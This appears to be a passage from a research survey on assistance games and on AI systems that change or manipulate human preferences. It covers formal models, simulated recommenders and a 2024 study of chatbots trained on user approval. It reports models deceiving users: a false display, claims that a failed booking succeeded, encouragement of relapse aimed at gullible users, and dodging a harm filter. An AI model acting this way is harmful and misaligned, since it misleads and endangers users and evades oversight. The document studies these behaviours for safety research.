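Their result for the human's behaviour is weaker than the one for her goal. If the data affect neither the world nor the reward and carry no information about how the world works, a direct learner's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. The 2016 game does not generally meet these conditions. When the woman in the paperclip example makes two staples, her action is evidence about θ, but it also produces staples and earns money. A machine could therefore have reasons to influence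 what she does besides learning from it.

Even a pure incentive to learn can be dangerous, since a machine might forcibly interrogate a person to find out what she wants. Designers must also specify how preferences produce behaviour, because the machine cannot learn this from data without observing the intended reward directly. If they assume that people act more or less rationally on fixed preferences θ, the machine cannot recognise behaviour it has distorted.

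Another design they analyse seems more promising for preferences that change. The machine judges its plans by its present reward function and plans as though that function would never be updated, so it has no reason to cause or prevent an update. A machine that served tea and coffee in this way would have no reason to advertise, because its plan would ignore the change in taste and count only the 0.05 cost. If the guest's taste changed for other reasons, the machine would serve the drink the guest now preferred.

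The guarantee requires the reward function to be private to the machine, meaning it affects the world only through the machine's actions. A reward function stored in a computer might meet that condition, but a person's preferences do not, because people act on them. In the cooking game from the 2024 theory, the person's tastes determine which jobs he does. A robot that accounts for this can gain by changing his tastes even if it never updates its own objective.

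### Goals that stay where they started

The formal papers that followed the 2016 game mostly changed what the players can see or increased the size of the problems a machine can solve. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah, Russell and eight colleagues, defined assistance games in which the players may see only part of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, takes its game from that paper and keeps θ "static", as in the 2016 game.

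Shah and colleagues also showed that if the human follows a known policy, a designer can treat her as part of the environment, which leaves the machine with an ordinary POMDP. The human's behaviour may still respond to what the machine does. For example, a modeller could include a guest who starts asking for tea after seeing a poster. The game would still score every drink by the θ drawn at the start, so the poster could change the guest's behaviour but not which drinks count as good.

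Other models change what somebody knows about θ. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the assistant learns nothing about θ until a set time, when it learns all of it, so it must work out how to act sensibly before it knows the goal. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), even the human does not know the reward function at first, and learns it from the rewards she receives. A robot can influence what she finds out, but not what she will find rewarding. As with Russell's example of durian, a fruit he had never tasted, she is discovering her preferences rather than changing them.

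*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* makes the robot's belief about θ, the human's preferences, central to the game. How the robot updates that belief depends on the human's whole policy, not just her latest action, because the same action means different things under different policies. θ itself stays fixed, as it does in all of these models.

### Misleading someone for her own good

An assistant may not be open with the person it helps even when her preferences, θ, are fixed. Emmons and colleagues study assistants that share a person's goals exactly and find three situations in which the best assistant still interferes with what she sees. They count an action as interference if another action would have the same effect on the world and on immediate reward but give her more information.

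An assistant may interfere with what a person sees in order to pass on what it knows. In one example, a woman wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Only the assistant knows which versions work with her other software, and it can only remove versions from the list she sees. Its best policy is to remove every incompatible version. If six versions are available and three work, she would succeed half the time with the full list and every time with the shortened one.

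Leaving entries off the list hides information from the human only if she doesn't know the assistant's policy. If she does know it, she can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible, and so learns more than she would from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, that avoids interference at the level of whole policies. However, that pair may require the human to follow an implausible convention, such as picking a computer she likes less in order to send a signal.

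Their next case is closer to manipulation. A woman is choosing between two computers for a job. Both use ordinary processors (CPUs) and differ only in brand, which matters a little to her. She cares much more about whether a computer uses graphics chips (GPUs), and the assistant will later have to make that choice for her. The assistant can make one of the CPU machines look like a GPU machine and watch which one she picks.

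Suppose the right brand is worth 1 to her and the right type is worth 10. With an honest display, she gets the right brand now, but the assistant later has to guess the type and is right half the time, so she averages 1 + 5 = 6. With the false display, she gets the right brand only half the time, but the assistant learns which type she prefers, so she averages 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

Human error gives the assistant another reason to withhold information. In one example, a command has two settings. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A full manual would tell the user how much each setting is worth, while a short summary would tell her only which is better. The user is modeled as choosing each setting with probability proportional to e raised to its expected value, so she errs more often when the values are close. With the summary, she compares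 an expected value of 4 with 0 and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she compares 1 with 0 half the time and often chooses wrongly. Her overall average is then 3.86, so the assistant does better by withholding the manual.

They also simulated a game in which a person chooses one of five products, and she and the assistant each see a different part of what the products are worth. When her choices were almost random, the assistant's best policy was to hide four of the products, which amounts to choosing for her. When she chose less randomly and the assistant knew nothing she didn't, hiding products only lowered the reward.

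The false display has several marks of manipulation: the assistant has an incentive to deceive her, it plans around her response, and she doesn't know what it is doing. The display leaves her better off by her own preferences, which is easy to judge only because those preferences (θ) are fixed. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant has no need to interfere if both sides can communicate freely, although they point out that real communication takes time and can fail. Their results concern what a person sees and believes, so they provide no evidence about whether an assistant would change what she wants.

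### Houses that nobody redesigns

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the assistant's score depends on the true reward and not on human feedback. The examples above support a weaker claim. Scoring the assistant on the true reward removes its incentive to win undeserved approval, but not its incentive to deceive somebody for her own benefit, as in the case of the disguised computer. Russell co-wrote both papers.

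The study's main achievement is handling more than 10^400 possible goals, when earlier studies had used about ten or fewer. An assistant helps a player build a house in an environment based on Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, but the assistant can't see the design. Each goal θ is a complete house, which the game draws from a collection at the start of an episode. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. Neither the player nor the assistant can change the design during the episode.

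AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's action. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

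The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest. This is the kind of deference that Russell hopes for, and it is easy to interpret because the design was fixed. To model how people build, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded them playing and showed each person the design as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. A player who came to prefer the taller walls after seeing them would still have lost points for leaving them up.

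They sketch how to train chatbots in the same way. A designer would collect written task descriptions, have one language model play a user with a given task, and have another judge at the end whether the conversation had completed it. The judge would still give a low score to an assistant that had only convinced the simulated user that it succeeded.

The judge is independent because it relies on a task description that predates the conversation. Suppose a user wants help with a resignation letter but decides during the conversation to keep her job. By the original description, the assistant has failed, whether it helped her think or wore her down. This would discourage an assistant from talking users into easier tasks, but it would also reward the assistant for holding them to what they first asked for.

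### Preferences that differ from round to round

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues go further than the other formal papers by letting the human want different things at different times. Their game has T rounds. "Nature", which stands for whatever determines preferences, first fixes the whole sequence θ^(1), …, θ^(T). In each round:

1. The human observes θ^(t) and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees the action, but not θ^(t), and responds.
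3. Both receive a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on their actions and on θ^(t).

This is the oblivious setting. The rounds share no world state, so what the assistant does in one round can affect a later one only through what the players have learned.

The players have to agree on a code. Suppose a guest may want tea, coffee or juice and can signal only by ringing a bell or knocking. In one possible code, a bell means tea and a knock means coffee. The human's policy assigns a signal to each preference, and the assistant's policy assigns a drink to each signal. The same code still works if the guest wants something different every day, which is why the model can allow so much change.

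To measure success, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players with the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with full knowledge of the preferences that occurred. The α-assistance regret is

α · max Σ_t r(π_H*, π_A*; θ^(t)) − Σ_t r(π_H^(t), π_A^(t); θ^(t)),

where the maximum is over all fixed pairs. With α = 1, regret is simply how much less the players earned than the best pair. Learning succeeds if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero.

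The guarantee is for α = 1 − 1/e, which means that in the long run the players earn on average at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It is set below 100% for computational reasons, since the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Three drinks and two signals allow only 2³ × 3² = 72 pairs, but ten preferences, ten signals and ten responses allow 10²⁰.

With k signals, the assistant can use at most k different responses. A simple method picks them one at a time, always adding the response that raises the total reward most. Each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible total. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of that total, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%, so the method achieves more than 63% of the best possible total. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method that also works when the preferences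 arrive one by one. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

Without prior coordination, regret can grow roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. If the players share a codebook before the game, it can grow roughly as T^(1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret over 10,000 rounds would be 1,000 without the codebook and 100 with it, or 0.1 and 0.01 per round.

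The difference comes from how much the assistant loses when the code changes. The human's algorithm revises its plan only about √T times. An assistant that has to relearn its responses after each of p revisions loses about √(pT) in total, which is about T^(3/4) when p is about √T. With a codebook, the human can encode the new plan in a string of actions, so the assistant does not have to rediscover it.

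The human's role in this is not very realistic. She has to compute a plan from all her past preferences, stick to it for long stretches, and sometimes choose actions for what they will teach the assistant. The assistant also has to observe the reward after every round, so it must be able to tell how satisfied she is. The theorems prove that efficient learning is possible when both sides follow suitable algorithms, but they don't guarantee it for an ordinary user.

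### When preferences respond to play

In the adaptive setting, nature chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the players can then do badly whatever learning method they use. Their proof uses the three drinks and two signals, with a reward of 1 for the right drink and 0 otherwise.

Whatever nature does over 600 rounds, at least one drink will be the guest's preference in no more than 200 of them. A fixed code that ignores this drink and uses one signal for each of the others is right at least 400 times, so the best pair in hindsight earns at least 400.

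The players do worse because nature can always choose a preference that they will serve correctly with a probability of at most one half. Suppose a guest who wants tea and a guest who wants coffee would each be served correctly more than half the time. Then one of the two signals must lead the assistant to serve tea more than half the time, and the other must lead it to serve coffee more than half the time. A guest who wants juice gets it less than half the time whichever signal he sends, so nature makes him want juice. The players can randomise, but they cannot coordinate their random choices to avoid this, because they choose independently given the history.

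The players' expected total is therefore at most 300, and their expected regret is at least 400 − 300 = 100. In general, with N preferences and N − 1 signals, expected regret is at least T(N − 2)/(2N). This bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average regret per round does not fall to zero however long they play.

The bound uses α = 1, a stricter standard than the 63.2% in the positive results. In the example, 63.2% of 400 is about 253, less than the 300 the players might earn, so the calculation doesn't rule out the weaker guarantee. It does rule it out with five preferences and four signals, because the best pair then earns at least 480 over 600 rounds, and 63.2% of 480 is just over 303, which is more than 300. The argument also needs fewer signals than preferences, so it doesn't cover a guest who can name his drink.

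The result applies only when the adaptive player is hostile and chooses whichever preference the players are worst at serving. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues need the oblivious setting because their guarantees have to hold in the worst case. People's tastes may change in response to an assistant through habit, boredom or learning, but people seldom change them to defeat it. The proof leaves open whether an assistant could learn well when preferences respond in these milder ways.

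An assistant that could choose the guest's preferences would make them as easy to serve as possible, which is the opposite of what hostile nature does. The following table compares three cases over 600 rounds, with α = 1.

| Who determines the preferences | The players earn | The best fixed pair earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature, in advance, with each drink wanted 200 times; the players use a best code from the start | 400 | 400 | 0 |
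| Hostile nature, in response to play | At most 300 on average | At least 400 | At least 100 on average |
| The assistant, which makes the guest want tea every time | 600 | 600 | 0 |

In the last case, which the model excludes, the assistant has removed every taste it could not serve, and its regret is zero. The model bases each round's reward on the preference in that round, as does the real-time objective that favours converting Bob to conspiracy theories. Regret compares the players with the best pair in hindsight, which faces the same preferences, so it cannot count the change itself as a loss. Regret would also be the same if the guest had come to love tea through a friend, a long stay abroad or an advertisement.

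Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest extending their work to long interactions under a single fixed preference and to assistants with private information. They do not mention preferences that respond to the assistant.

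## Simulated recommender systems that are penalised for shifting preferences

In Russell's click-through argument, a recommender changes its users because changed users click more. This is hard to test on a live platform. Nobody can observe users' preferences directly, and companies rarely permit studies that might damage their reputation, as Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023. Researchers have therefore turned to simulated users, whose preferences they can set and read at any time. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues, including Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, tested a remedy on simulated users. They trained a recommender to hold users' attention, but penalised it when users' preferences moved away from what they might have become without the recommender.

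### Systems that learned to change their users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that are supposed to ignore the future. In one of their games, a system that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. A system trained only for immediate reward should not cooperate, and with a standard training method it almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that had been cooperating were already gaining points from it when they were compared with the others, so they tended to be kept and copied. The result supports Russell's endnote about A/B testing, since no single copy was planning ahead.

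Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a toy news recommender. They assumed that showing users a topic always makes them more interested in it, so some drift was inevitable. Population-based training made the system better at predicting clicks, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. They then tried moving each copy of the system to a different set of users at every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This solved the problem in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

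Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested a system that plans ahead. It shows a simulated user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Based on studies of polarisation on social media, they assumed that an article from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on articles from the user's own side.

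One simulated user begins by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. The system spends roughly the first quarter of the session finding out whether he leans left or right. It then shows him mostly right-wing articles, which he dislikes, before switching to left-wing ones for the second half. Showing him seven right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.1 clicks. If they raised his click rate for left-wing articles to 75%, the highest the simulation allows, the last 15 articles would bring in 5.25 extra clicks. Centrist users, whom the system cannot polarise, get articles they like.

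However, a much cruder method got about as many clicks. It picked sources at random for ten articles and then stayed with whichever had done best. Although tampering brought in barely any more clicks than this, the system learned to tamper every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. A company that looked only at total clicks would have had trouble telling the two strategies apart.

### How the 2022 users choose and change

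Carroll and colleagues give each user a hidden internal state, which includes a list of numbers, u, that represents the user's preferences. Every item has a matching list, x. The item's value to the user is u · x, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. At each step the recommender shows a slate of items and the user picks one. The recommender observes the slates and choices but never u.

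To infer preferences from choices, the researchers assume they know how one leads to the other:

P(x | slate, u) ∝ (share of x in the slate) · e^(β u · x)

β measures how consistently the user picks what he values most. Suppose his preferences are (0.9, 0.1) and the slate is split evenly between items (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are worth 0.9 and 0.1 to him. He picks the better item 69% of the time with β = 1 and 96% of the time with β = 4. The average value of his choice rises from 0.65 to 0.87, although his preferences and the slate are the same.

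The simulation uses this effect to create an incentive for manipulation. It represents each preference as a direction on a circle, and most users start near 130°. Their β is 1 around 80° and 4 around 270°, where they choose more consistently, so a recommender can gain by moving them towards 270°. This gives Russell's remark about predictable users a precise meaning, but the researchers built in the incentive deliberately, and they say that not every real platform will have one.

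The simulated users change according to an economic theory of chosen preferences, in which people drift towards tastes that suit what they expect to be offered. When they consider a new taste, they give 90% of the weight to their current preferences and 10% to the new ones. Their expectations exaggerate the mix of items they last saw, because the model cubes the share of each kind. If a slate is half sport, a quarter news and a quarter music, the cubed shares are in the ratio 8:1:1, so the user expects the next slate to be 80% sport. A feed can therefore shift users' preferences towards sport by leading them to expect mostly sport.

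### Predicting preferences under a new recommender

A company that wanted to use the method would not know these rules of change, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to learn them from records of slates and choices:

1. The network takes a user's history and produces a probability for each preference he might have at the next step.
2. The assumed choice rule turns those probabilities into a prediction of what he will pick from the next slate.
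3. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices that users made.

The researchers forecast the effect of an undeployed recommender by having it produce a slate, simulating the user's choice, adding both to the user's history and repeating. They averaged many such runs to estimate how the user's preferences were likely to change. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each and tested it on another 2,500. Its preference estimates were nearly as good as those from an exact calculation using the true rules for how preferences change.

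The training data suited the task because, in half of the histories, the recommender showed an evenly mixed slate 80% of the time, and the researchers later used the same kind of slate to define natural change. A commercial platform has little reason to collect records of people using an almost random feed.

The penalty also requires estimating what a user would prefer today if he had used a different recommender from the start, which is harder. One network infers his initial preferences from his later choices, and another uses them to predict what he would prefer now under the other recommender. These estimates were somewhat less accurate.

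Carroll and colleagues also gave the network a choice rule with the wrong values of β. It still estimated preferences about as well as the exact calculation did, though its estimates got worse as the errors in the rule grew. A wrong rule also worsened the network's predictions of what users would click on. A company can check those predictions, so it would have some warning that the rule was wrong. The researchers did not train a penalised recommender with a wrong choice rule, so the study does not establish how well the penalty would work with one.

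### Safe shifts and the distance from them

Penalising a recommender for shifting preferences requires a standard for acceptable change. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be particularly harmful and treat large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define good changes.

One possible standard is the user's initial preferences, which treats any change as unwanted. The researchers call this "very crude", since people change their minds all the time. The other is natural shifts, the way preferences would develop if users knew about all the available content and had full control over how their tastes evolved. No such users exist, so the researchers substitute a random recommender, which at least does not choose items for a purpose.

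The distance between the preferences a recommender induces and the safe ones is

D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe],

where x_t is the item that the user picks at step t. Suppose he picks (1, 0), his induced preference is (0.9, 0.1) and his safe preference would have been (0.4, 0.6). The item is worth 0.9 to him as he is and 0.4 to him as he would have been, so this step adds 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 to the penalty.

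D measures how much the change in preferences inflates the value of what the recommender gets the user to choose. It can be negative, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the same user had picked (0, 1), the step would have contributed 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 and cancelled the penalty, although his preferences had moved just as far.

The training objective is engagement minus a weighted penalty for each standard. Writing ν₁ and ν₂ for the weights, it comes to

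(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) · (value by current preferences) + ν₁ · (value by initial preferences) + ν₂ · (value by natural preferences).

Carroll and colleagues give the three values equal weight, so the penalised recommender is designed to satisfy the user's current preferences, his earlier ones, and those he might have had. This combines three of the eight objectives in the 2024 theory. With these weights, the machine in the tea example would ask instead of advertising.

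### What the penalty changed

The researchers compared myopic recommenders, which count only the next choice, with recommenders that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead. The table gives average totals per user, and each column scores the chosen items by a different set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
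| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement (first column) but did worst by the other two standards. It gathered users around 270°, while under random recommendations they tended to drift the other way, towards 80°. An item at 270° is worth 1 to a user who has moved there, but −0.77 to one who still prefers 130° and −0.98 to one who has drifted to 80°. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

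Carroll and colleagues report that the unpenalised planner was 35% worse than the myopic system, which was 40% worse than the penalised planner. Both figures refer to the sum in the last column, which the penalised planner was trained to maximise. Its higher score therefore shows that the training worked, but is not independent evidence that users were better off. That depends on whether the initial and natural preferences were good standards.

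The penalty also reduced engagement by more than the paper suggests when it calls the loss slight. It cut the planner's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The penalised planner's engagement was only 8% below that of the unpenalised myopic system, so how much engagement a company would lose depends on which kind of recommender it was using before. The penalised planner also served users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). Someone whose tastes had changed for good reasons would have found the feed a little out of date.

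All these figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A company would more likely train its recommender on the network's imitation of users, then judge the result with the same network. The study tested this setup for the systems that plan ahead.

| Trained on | Penalty | True sum | Sum as the network estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated users | No | 6.33 | 8.91 |
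| The simulated users | Yes | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| The network's imitation | No | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| The network's imitation | Yes | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty still worked almost as well, and the network correctly rated both penalised systems far above both unpenalised ones. But it overestimated the worst system, giving it +1.48 when its true score by natural preferences was −1.83. A company could therefore use the method to choose between two very different recommenders, but it would be a poor guide to whether either was acceptable.

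### Taking away the incentive instead

Penalising change gives a recommender an incentive to keep people near the chosen standard. Krueger and colleagues had pointed out that having no incentive to change someone's preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them. They said that having no incentive to change them is often better, because people should be free to change in response to good arguments.

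In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) designed a system with neither incentive. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, and preferences are their main example. Their system ignores any reward it would gain through the delicate part, scoring each action as if preferences would develop in some default way whichever action it took.

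They illustrate this with a robot fetching ice cream. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the robot could push him into a river. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes him. The path-specific robot calculates its reward as if he would stay where he is, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, this robot takes the short path, because it responds to changes that have already happened. A recommender built this way would follow a user's new interests without trying to create them.

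Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in the news simulation from 2020. Users' interests drifted more slowly, and the system predicted clicks about as well as before. Interests still drifted because users in that simulation come to like whatever they see, and even a completely random recommender caused some drift. Removing the incentive to change preferences is safe only if they are what the paper calls stable, meaning that a system that isn't trying to change them is unlikely to do harm by accident. If the articles that most interest a reader also happen to radicalise him, a recommender can radicalise him just by serving his interests.

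The penalty has an advantage here because it applies to accidental shifts as well as profitable ones. But the drift in preferences under the random recommender is also a problem for Carroll and colleagues, because they use that recommender to represent no influence.

### How people change

What a random feed does to people depends on their psychology. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, criticise the recommender study for borrowing its theory of chosen preferences without discussing whether that theory applies to recommenders. Hadfield-Menell is an author of both papers. Curmei and colleagues model three effects that psychologists have documented:

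- Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often. After each item v, preferences move a fraction γ of the way towards it, so u becomes u + γ(v − u). With γ = 0.1, one viewing of (1, 0) moves a user from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.46, 0.54).
- Under operant conditioning, people move towards items that turn out better than they expected and away from items that disappoint them.
- Under hedonic adaptation, people return to a personal baseline whatever they see.

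The natural-shift standard means something different under each of these effects. In simulations of mere exposure, users with a random feed ended up with no strong tastes, because each item pulled them in a different direction. A penalty based on that standard would therefore treat any strong interest that users developed as unnatural. Under pure hedonic adaptation, every recommender leaves users with the same preferences as a random one, so the penalty is always zero. Simulated operant conditioning made preferences swing back and forth. Curmei and colleagues had not found this pattern in the psychological literature and thought their formula might be wrong.

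They also found that showing people a wide variety of content is not a reliable safeguard. They built a recommender that only offers items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved, so the user keeps shifting from one interest to the next. It was designed to change what users liked through exposure alone, and by doing so it achieved both more engagement and more variety than a standard method.

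In the paper, none of these models is fitted to data from people using a real recommender, and the psychological experiments behind them were mostly short. In one advertising study, each extra viewing of a product raised its attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Such results make a mere-exposure effect plausible, but they don't show how months of using a feed would change someone.

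### Changes that people want

Suppose the user who went from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.1) had been hoping to develop a taste for classical music, and the recommender helped him do so. The recommender still incurs a penalty of 0.5, the same as if it had hooked him on gambling videos. Ashton and Franklin's main objection is that the penalty ignores whether the user wants the change. They find the reasoning behind it promising but the execution lacking, and they object to path-specific objectives and frozen preference models on the same grounds. Preventing people from acquiring tastes they want may leave them stuck with tastes they would rather lose.

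A better measure of natural preference change would not solve this problem. Franklin and colleagues argue that any description of the preferences someone would have under ideal conditions, such as full information and time to reflect, depends on meta-preferences about which conditions are ideal. This applies to the ideal user imagined by Carroll and colleagues, who knows about all the content and has full control over his own tastes. Someone who would rather be surprised, or guided by a good teacher, might not accept that ideal.

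Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders ask for users' consent. Before showing an item, a recommender would tell users how the item was likely to change them and let them decline it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it had inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether they recognise that taste as their own. Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences) to be more stable than ordinary ones. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy.

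Carroll and colleagues can best reply that they never claimed their list of safe shifts was complete. They write that the method will penalise some harmless recommenders, and that a large distance from the safe shifts should prompt further investigation. Existing systems apply no penalty for changing a user's preferences, which is surely wrong, and a roughly estimated penalty may be better. Designers could expand the safe list to include changes that a user has asked for. Relying on consent would also require forecasting how each item will affect the user, which Carroll and colleagues' network is designed to do.

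This reply works well when people use the distance to audit a recommender, because they can investigate a false alarm and dismiss it. It works less well in training, where the penalty automatically steers the system away from the classical music and the user never finds out what he was not shown. Carroll seems to have accepted part of the criticism, since in 2023 he and his co-authors, including Ashton, saw "significant problems" in using a person's initial state as the baseline. According to the 2024 theory, even a perfectly measured natural-shift objective could push Derek into poetry.

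*Constructive Alignment* combines the two approaches. Its system would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being, but the person's meta-preferences would limit which policies it could use, including how far those policies could shift what the person wants or believes. This puts the limit where Ashton and Franklin want it, but designers would have to find out each person's meta-preferences.

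### Real data, and a verdict

The 2022 study used only simulated users. Records from a real platform can't replace them, because they show how people responded to the recommender in use at the time, not how they would respond to a new one. The records also never include users' true preferences, so the estimates can't be checked against them.

Researchers have used real data to study related questions. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) investigates whether Amazon's book recommendations made it harder over time for customers to change their preferences, using only a biased fraction of the data that Amazon's system works from. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) detects changes in the genres that readers choose, such as a sudden loss of interest in children's books, so that a recommender can adapt to them. Neither paper tests a penalty for shifting preferences,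 so the evidence that one would protect people still comes from simulated users whose psychology the experimenters specified.

The penalty works around the fixed-preference assumption and also partly repairs it, because the recommender can change what users want and the objective specifies which preferences count and by how much. But the designers chose those weights by hand, and the weights don't guarantee the user any protection. Suppose leaving a user's preferences alone scores 0.3 by his current, initial and natural preferences alike, for a total of 0.9. Changing them scores 1.0 by his new preferences, 0.1 by his initial ones and 0 by his natural ones, for a total of 1.1. The penalised recommender changes his preferences, although he is worse off by his initial and natural preferences, which were supposed to protect him.

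## Language models trained on user approval

A chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collects a signal much like a recommender's click counts. If developers train it to earn more approval, it can succeed by becoming more useful or by getting people to approve of answers that are no better. Micah Carroll, who led the 2022 recommender study and the 2024 theoretical work, next studied this problem in language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) again used simulated users. Its co-authors include Anca Dragan but not Russell.

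### Four ways to please a simulated user

The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all the test conversations. The researchers put it in four settings where the easiest way to earn a high rating was to behave badly.

| Setting | The simulated user | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as drink or steal | Support for the wish | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
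| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after going ahead, which raises later ratings | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | Hints at an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

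In each round of training, the model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make the model produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, and repeated the process with the adjusted model. KTO suits feedback buttons because, unlike ordinary RLHF, it doesn't need comparisons between answers.

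Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, asked whether she could take medication from work and sell it. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the most the model could learn was to influence a user in one reply to get a better rating for the next. Extending conversations to as many as ten steps made training unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

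### Finding the few who can be influenced

Most people in therapy would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sound advice.

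An example with invented ratings shows why this is hard to notice. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and rate encouragement to relapse 9 and sound advice 5, while other users rate them 2 and 7. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average rating of 6.96. Encouraging only the gameable users to relapse raises the average to 7.04. A developer who watched the average would see almost no change, even though one user in fifty was getting advice to relapse.

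The model could identify gameable users without being told who they were. In one variant, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the model learned the pattern faster than before. In another, all users opened with the same kinds of messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It made more mistakes in this variant, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

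Standard tests largely failed to detect the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety training data into every round. Even when this made up three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, although it improved benchmark scores. Second, they had a different model, GPT-4o-mini, identify harmful conversations and remove them before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about success and learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This happened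 even though the researchers had told the filter model that users could not see booking errors. In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the trained model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

### Approval, beliefs and preferences

These experiments showed that models can learn to win approval from simulated users by harmful means. They did not show that anyone's preferences changed, because nobody measured what a user wanted before and after interacting with the model.

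In therapy talk and political questions, the model can win approval without changing the user, who already wants encouragement or agreement. A false report of a booking changes what the traveller believes, but she still wants a ticket, so her θ is the same and she will be angry when she reaches the airport. Action advice comes closest to changing a preference, because an undecided user ends up smoking. But the model may have done this by hiding the risks, which again changes what the user believes. The researchers also built the link between harmful actions and better ratings into the setup, and they describe that part as unrealistic.

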